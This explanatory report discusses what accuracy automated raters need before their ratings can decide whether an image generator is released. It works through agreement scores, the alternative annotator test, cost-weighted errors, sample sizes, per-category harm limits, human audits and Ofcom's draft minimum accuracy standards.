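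The published sensitivity is consistent with one miss among the 100 passed conversations that were labeled. If 1% of all 47,398 passed conversations were misses, there would be about 474 more cases, the true rate would be about 4.0%, and the model's sensitivity would be about 76%. But one miss in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from just over 3% to about 8%. If the researchers had labeled 1,000 passed conversations and found ten misses, the range would have narrowed to about 3.5% to 4.8%.

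## How reliable must ratings be before they can decide a release?

A model rater is reliable enough to decide a release if its likely errors wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a developer will launch an image generator only if at most 1% of 3,000 test images are harmful, and the rater's specificity is 99%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. If the rater flags 300 images, only about 30 are false alarms, and the developer can hold the generator back without human review. If it flags 35, nearly all of them could be false alarms, so the ratings alone can't decide the release.

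A developer could set a reliability standard by requiring a minimum agreement score, by requiring the rater to do about as well as a person, or by working out a limit from the consequences of missing harm and wrongly blocking images.

### A minimum agreement score

The simplest rule is a minimum level of agreement with policy raters, such as a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.800. The developer can set this threshold before the test and outsiders can check whether the ratings meet it, which makes a bad result hard to explain away.

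Choosing a cut-off is difficult, and the usual ones are rules of thumb from other fields. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that no universal threshold exists for scores such as F1, because the right one varies with the task. Requiring 60% agreement with the majority of human raters would have reversed two of their test's decisions. When crowd workers classified the relationship between two words, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on only 39% of items, yet it qualified as a replacement for a worker because the workers often disagreed with each other. When experts compared chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% and didn't qualify, though the experts had labeled fewer items, which also makes it harder to qualify.

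Agreement statistics such as kappa depend on how common harmful images are in the test set, so a developer could get a rater over a minimum score by adding harmful images to the set. A minimum score is therefore most useful for screening out bad raters on a fixed set of images, alongside separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

### As good as a person

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test asks whether using the model is as good a choice as hiring another person. It has six steps:

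1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 images, and the model labels the same ones. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100.
2. Leave out Ana. For each image, compare how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with Ana. Suppose the model and Ana do equally well on 80 images, the model does better on 8, and Ana does better on 12.
3. Calculate each one's advantage probability, which is the share of images on which it does at least as well as the other. Ties count for both, so the model's is 0.88 and Ana's is 0.92.
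4. Lower Ana's figure by a margin, $\varepsilon$, because the model is cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than Ana's reduced one.
5. Repeat this for Ben and Carla, and correct for running several tests. With three people, the correction compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If they are 0.0003 for Ana, 0.012 for Ben and 0.08 for Carla, the model wins against Ana and Ben.
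6. Divide the wins by the number of people. The winning rate here is 2/3, and the model passes if it is at least 0.5.

The fourth step uses a one-sided paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

For each of the $n$ images, $d$ is 1 if the person did better, −1 if the model did and 0 for a tie. Across the images, $d$ has average $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$. For Ana, $\bar d$ is 0.04 and $s$ is about 0.45, so a margin of 0.2 gives $t = -3.6$ and the p-value of 0.0003.

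The best argument for this standard is that it adjusts to the difficulty of the task. It doesn't require 95% agreement on images where people agree 80% of the time, and it allows a model to do better than people.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a successor that also works when different people label different images. It repeatedly draws three human labels per image, swaps one for the model's, and measures how far alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 could fall no lower than 0.56. About 100 items were often enough, though yes-or-no labels need more.

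This test worked well on photos of objects with known correct answers. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each extra prompt is another chance to pass. The five image datasets cover tasks such as recognizing objects and facial expressions, not harm.

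Parity with human raters is a seriously weak standard when harm is rare. Suppose three people agree that 5 of 100 images are harmful, and a model rates every image harmless. The model ties with each person on 95 images and does worse on 5, so it misses all the harm but still passes Calderon and colleagues' basic test, even with the strictest suggested margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues describe the same problem in a text dataset and propose giving more weight to images with the rarer label. This weighting lowers the model's advantage probability (its chance of doing at least as well as a person) to 0.5, and it fails. But the weighted sample is only as informative as about 19 ordinary images, so a developer would need many more harmful images.

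The margin is also a poor fit for safety because it reflects how much money and effort the model saves, so it is largest when the human raters are experts. With the margin of 0.1 used for crowd workers, the model would not have won against Ana (p = 0.09). Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing another margin, and a developer running a release test should probably consider those consequences first.

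Matching one person may also be too low a standard. If the model replaces a panel of five and a senior reviewer, the developer should compare it with their combined accuracy. A model can also pass by making the same mistakes as people, or by matching most people while failing a smaller group. In a test of chatbot safety, four models passed against the whole pool of raters, but three of them failed against the Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass if agreement is low enough. The public's reliability on DIVE, the set of images chosen for disagreement, is 0.24, only just above that limit.

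### What each error costs

A cost-based standard starts from the consequences. If $c_m$ is the cost of missing a harmful image and $c_b$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, the average cost per image is

$$c_m\,\theta\,(1-Se) + c_b\,(1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

where $\theta$ is the share of images that are harmful, $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity.

The earlier lenient and strict raters had identical F1 scores, but the lenient one missed 40 harmful images and raised no false alarms, while the strict one missed 10 and raised 50. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the lenient rater is better, with 40 errors against 60. If a miss is ten times as bad, the strict rater is much better, with a weighted total of 150 against 400. The two are equal when a miss is about 1.7 times as bad, so a developer who is sure that it is at least twice as bad can choose the strict rater without settling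 on an exact ratio.

If a rater's score is a trustworthy probability of harm, blocking an image is worthwhile when the score is above $c_b/(c_m + c_b)$, where $c_m$ is the loss from missing a harmful image and $c_b$ is the loss from blocking a harmless one. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is about 2%.

This standard fits a release decision best, because it distinguishes errors that the other two treat alike. But the weights assigned to those errors are largely guesswork, and the developer has a motive to underweight missed images, because a delayed launch costs it money while a missed image mostly harms other people. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* quotes draft guidance in which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes a similar trade-off between removing legitimate content and failing to detect harm. Describing the trade-off doesn't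 settle the weights. A developer can at least publish the ones it used and show whether its decision would change if a miss counted five times as much.

### A 1% limit on 3,000 images

A 1% limit allows 30 harmful images in 3,000. A rater with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 30 of 3,000 harmless images, so a generator that produces no harmful images would still exceed the limit by chance in almost half of tests.

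A generator that produced 15 harmful images, half the limit, would usually fail too, because a rater with 90% sensitivity would flag about 43 images, or 1.4%, about 30 of them harmless. At ten seconds an image, one person could check all 43 in about seven minutes.

The alternative is to correct the measured rate for the rater's errors, but this requires a very precise estimate of the rater's specificity. If people found that the rater wrongly flagged 5 of 500 harmless images, it could plausibly raise from about 13 to 70 false alarms in a test of 3,000 images.

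Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into the gate. They distinguish wrongly approving an unsafe model from wrongly withholding a safe one, and put a cap on the chance of wrongly approving. Their method first uses the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to convert the limit on the true harm rate, $\alpha$, into $\alpha'$, the share of images that the rater would flag at that limit. With 99% specificity, 90% sensitivity and a 1% limit, $\alpha'$ is 1.89%, or 57 flags. The developer then subtracts a safety margin. For a 5% chance of wrong approval, the highest permitted share is

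$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless images that people labeled to measure the rater.

If people labeled 100 harmful and 500 harmless images, the permitted number of flags would drop from 57 to 31, and a generator that produced no harmful images would still fail about four times in ten. If they labeled 5,000 harmless images instead of 500, the limit would be 42 flags and the same generator would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues tested their method on text, but the calculation is the same for images. For a single release, checking a few dozen flags is much less work than labeling 5,000 images.

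The developer also has to decide whether the 1% limit applies to the test results or to the generator's true rate. If people confirm 30 harmful images in 3,000, the true rate could easily be above 1%. The developer can be 95% confident that it is below 1% only if people confirm 20 or fewer, assuming the test found every harmful image among the 3,000.

### How many images are enough?

If a rater misses a share $m$ of harmful images, the chance that it catches all of $n$ such images is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

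$$m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses among $n$ known harmful images, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$. Showing a miss rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 harmful images, and showing one under 0.1% takes about 3,000. Any misses raise the number:

| Misses found | Harmful images needed to show a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The developer must choose the number beforehand. Adding images after each miss until the result looks good enough would make the 95% meaningless.

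The harmful images used to test a rater also have to come from somewhere other than that rater. If the test used only the images that the grader marked as violating in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, for example, it would leave out every harmful image that the grader missed. People would have to find the images, or at least look through a sample of what the grader passed.

The same rule limits what a result of zero can show. In the Images 2.5 card, neither new generator showed the user a harmful image in response to an extremism prompt. OpenAI doesn't give the number of these prompts, but the percentages suggest 39. The baseline's 2.56% is 1 in 39, and the other figures, such as 15.4% and 84.6%, also correspond to whole numbers out of 39. A multiple such as 78 would fit too. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful images shown is about 7% with 39 prompts and about 4% with 78. Either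 way, the test can't show that the rate is below 1%, even if every automated label is correct.

### Different limits for different harms

If a single limit applies to all images, a good result in one category can hide a bad one in another. Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 generators, had a rate of only 0.36% on hate prompts, so adding more hate prompts would lower its overall rate without making the generator safer.

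Separate limits can also reflect how bad each kind of error is. A developer might adopt something like this, with invented numbers:

| Kind of image | Main concern | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real person | Lasting harm to the person shown | Any confirmed case stops the launch until it is fixed |
| Graphic violence | Harm to viewers, but also the loss of news and first-aid images | Under 1% harmful images shown, and under 2% of harmless ones blocked |
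| Political satire | Blocking legitimate expression | A stricter limit on false alarms than on misses |

Severity also matters within a category. Finding ten mildly bloody pictures in a test is less worrying than finding one picture of torture, so the developer could allow some of the first kind and none of the second.

Setting a separate limit for each category requires more images. Nine categories with 300 prompts each need 2,700 prompts in total. Separate limits also make a good generator more likely to fail at least one category by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of nine categories, and the results are independent, it passes all nine only 63% of the time. The developer should therefore decide in advance how to handle one narrow failure, for example by allowing a single retest with a larger set of new prompts.

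Sensitivity can also differ by who is in the picture. OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material missed more of the images tagged as showing Black children. A classifier with such a gap could still meet a minimum for overall sensitivity, which setting a minimum for each group would prevent. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published error rates help organizations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve people. They also point out that possessing this material is a crime in most of the world. Developers therefore can't generate 300 test images for this category, which has the strictest limit, and have to work with an authorized body instead.

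### When the policy has to change

A better rater can't resolve every disagreement. If policy raters understand the cooking-school poster, with its bleeding hand, but disagree about whether the exception for teaching covers it, the policy is too unclear to settle the case, and no model's rating of the poster can be right or wrong.

Calderon and colleagues note that a model is less likely to pass their test when human raters disagree a lot with each other, for example because the guidelines are unclear. A failed test may therefore be a reason to check the policy before replacing the model. If raters still disagree once they have the full context, the developer can ask them which rule they are applying. If they cite the same rule but read it differently, whoever is responsible for the policy should decide what it means.

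How a developer counts disputed images can determine whether a model is released. Suppose people find 18 clearly harmful images among 3,000 and disagree about 15 more. The measured harm rate is 0.6% without the disputed images and 1.1% with them, so whether the model meets a 1% limit depends on how the developer reads the policy. Someone who doesn't know the totals should decide how to count the disputed images, so that they can't interpret the policy to suit the launch, and the developer should publish both rates.

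### Which images should people check?

Full automation is the cheapest option. A developer could also have people check the images that the model is unsure about, or a random sample that includes images the model passed. The following invented test of 3,000 images has 40 harmful ones, a true rate of 1.3%:

| Model's rating | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently flagged | 25 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 5 | 95 |
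| Confidently passed | 10 | 2,860 |

Suppose that the model would flag half of the uncertain images if left to decide alone, and that people label everything they check correctly.

| Method | Images people check | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 2.7% |
| People check uncertain images | 100 | 1.2% |
| People check uncertain and flagged images | 130 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus 600 random images the model passed | 730 | 1.3% on average |

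Full automation doubles the measured harm rate because most of the flags on uncertain images are false alarms. Checking the uncertain images removes those false alarms but leaves the model's confident mistakes. Checking all the flags as well makes the measured rate too low, because it removes every false alarm but finds none of the ten harmful images that the model confidently rated safe. A generator with a true rate of 1.3% then just meets a 1% limit.

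Only the random audit can find those misses. A sample of 600 would contain about two of them, and the developer would scale that up to about ten among all 2,870 passed images. With two misses found, the true harm rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.1%, but even that rough estimate is enough to show that the generator probably doesn't meet the limit. The reviewers shouldn't see the model's ratings.

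Companies have good reasons to use a different design in a live product, where people can't look at everything. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a process in which internal experts review suspected child abuse only when a classifier flags it. The review protects users from automatic penalties based on false alarms, but it can't reveal what the classifier misses.

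A developer could still let the model rater stop a launch on its own when it flags far more images than false alarms could explain, while requiring people to check before any launch goes ahead. A mistaken stop would delay the launch, but a person could then shorten the delay.

### The case against human review

Human raters are slow, but this matters much less for a release test than for a live service. One person could rate the 730 images in the example in about two hours. If three people each rated all of them, the work would take about six hours in total.

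Another objection is that the work harms the people who do it. Rodriguez and colleagues count protecting investigators from large volumes of traumatic material among the benefits of automatic classifiers. A random audit of passed images exposes reviewers to relatively little harmful material, since only about two of the 600 in the example are harmful, compared with 30 of the 130 flagged and uncertain ones. A developer can also limit reviewers' hours, let them opt out of categories, and show them images small or in gray at first. Small gray images hide details, so borderline cases may need a second look at full size. The developer should leave the review of child abuse material to authorized specialists.

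The strongest objection is that people are unreliable too. A person with 99% specificity who rated 3,000 harmless images would also wrongly flag about 30, enough to use up a 1% limit. Models sometimes do better than people, as nine of Omar and colleagues' 45 combinations did on photos of objects.

A majority vote among several human reviewers removes most of their accidental mistakes. Voting works less well on borderline images, but a senior reviewer or a clearer policy can settle those. Human review can be useful without being more accurate than the model, as long as it catches mistakes that the model makes. If a model doesn't recognize an extremist symbol, it will miss the symbol every time, and a reviewer who misses it half the time will still reveal the problem. The developer needs outside specialists to find what both reviewers and the model miss, such as a new coded symbol.

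### Have regulators set a minimum?

No regulator or standards body seems to have set a minimum accuracy for the automated ratings that developers use to decide whether to release image generators. The closest official standard is British and covers tools that detect terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse on online services.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The Act's section on *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* defines this as technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom released its draft in May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on September 4.

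Ofcom's *[Draft] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) sets minimum scores for the evidence about a tool, but no maximum error rate. Assessors award 5 points for robust evidence on a question, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. To pass, a tool needs at least 80 out of 100 on performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, and 60 both overall and on each of four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

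Ofcom's annex *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives five sample questions on performance metrics, so a score of 80 would mean full marks on at least four. Developers must report the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a tool flags, but the annex sets no maximum for it. Full marks on overall performance require independent verification and large, diverse tests. The annex also covers how a tool handles low-confidence cases and whether people review all, some or none of what it detects.

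The draft standards include a check against expert human judgment where possible, particularly for complex cases, but they don't require the same test for every tool. Ofcom's consultation *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) proposed adding a stage of independent performance testing. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns. Two accredited tools could therefore have quite different error rates.

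The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, doesn't appear to have set a minimum reliability for raters either. In October 2026, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, sent the Board a comment titled *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which asks companies to consider context and human oversight when they design and evaluate these systems. One of its examples is an AI-generated video that celebrates the Holocaust and uses a juice-box emoji as code for Jews. A rater could score well on thousands of ordinary images and still misinterpret the emoji, so even with an official minimum, people would need to update the tests as such codes change.
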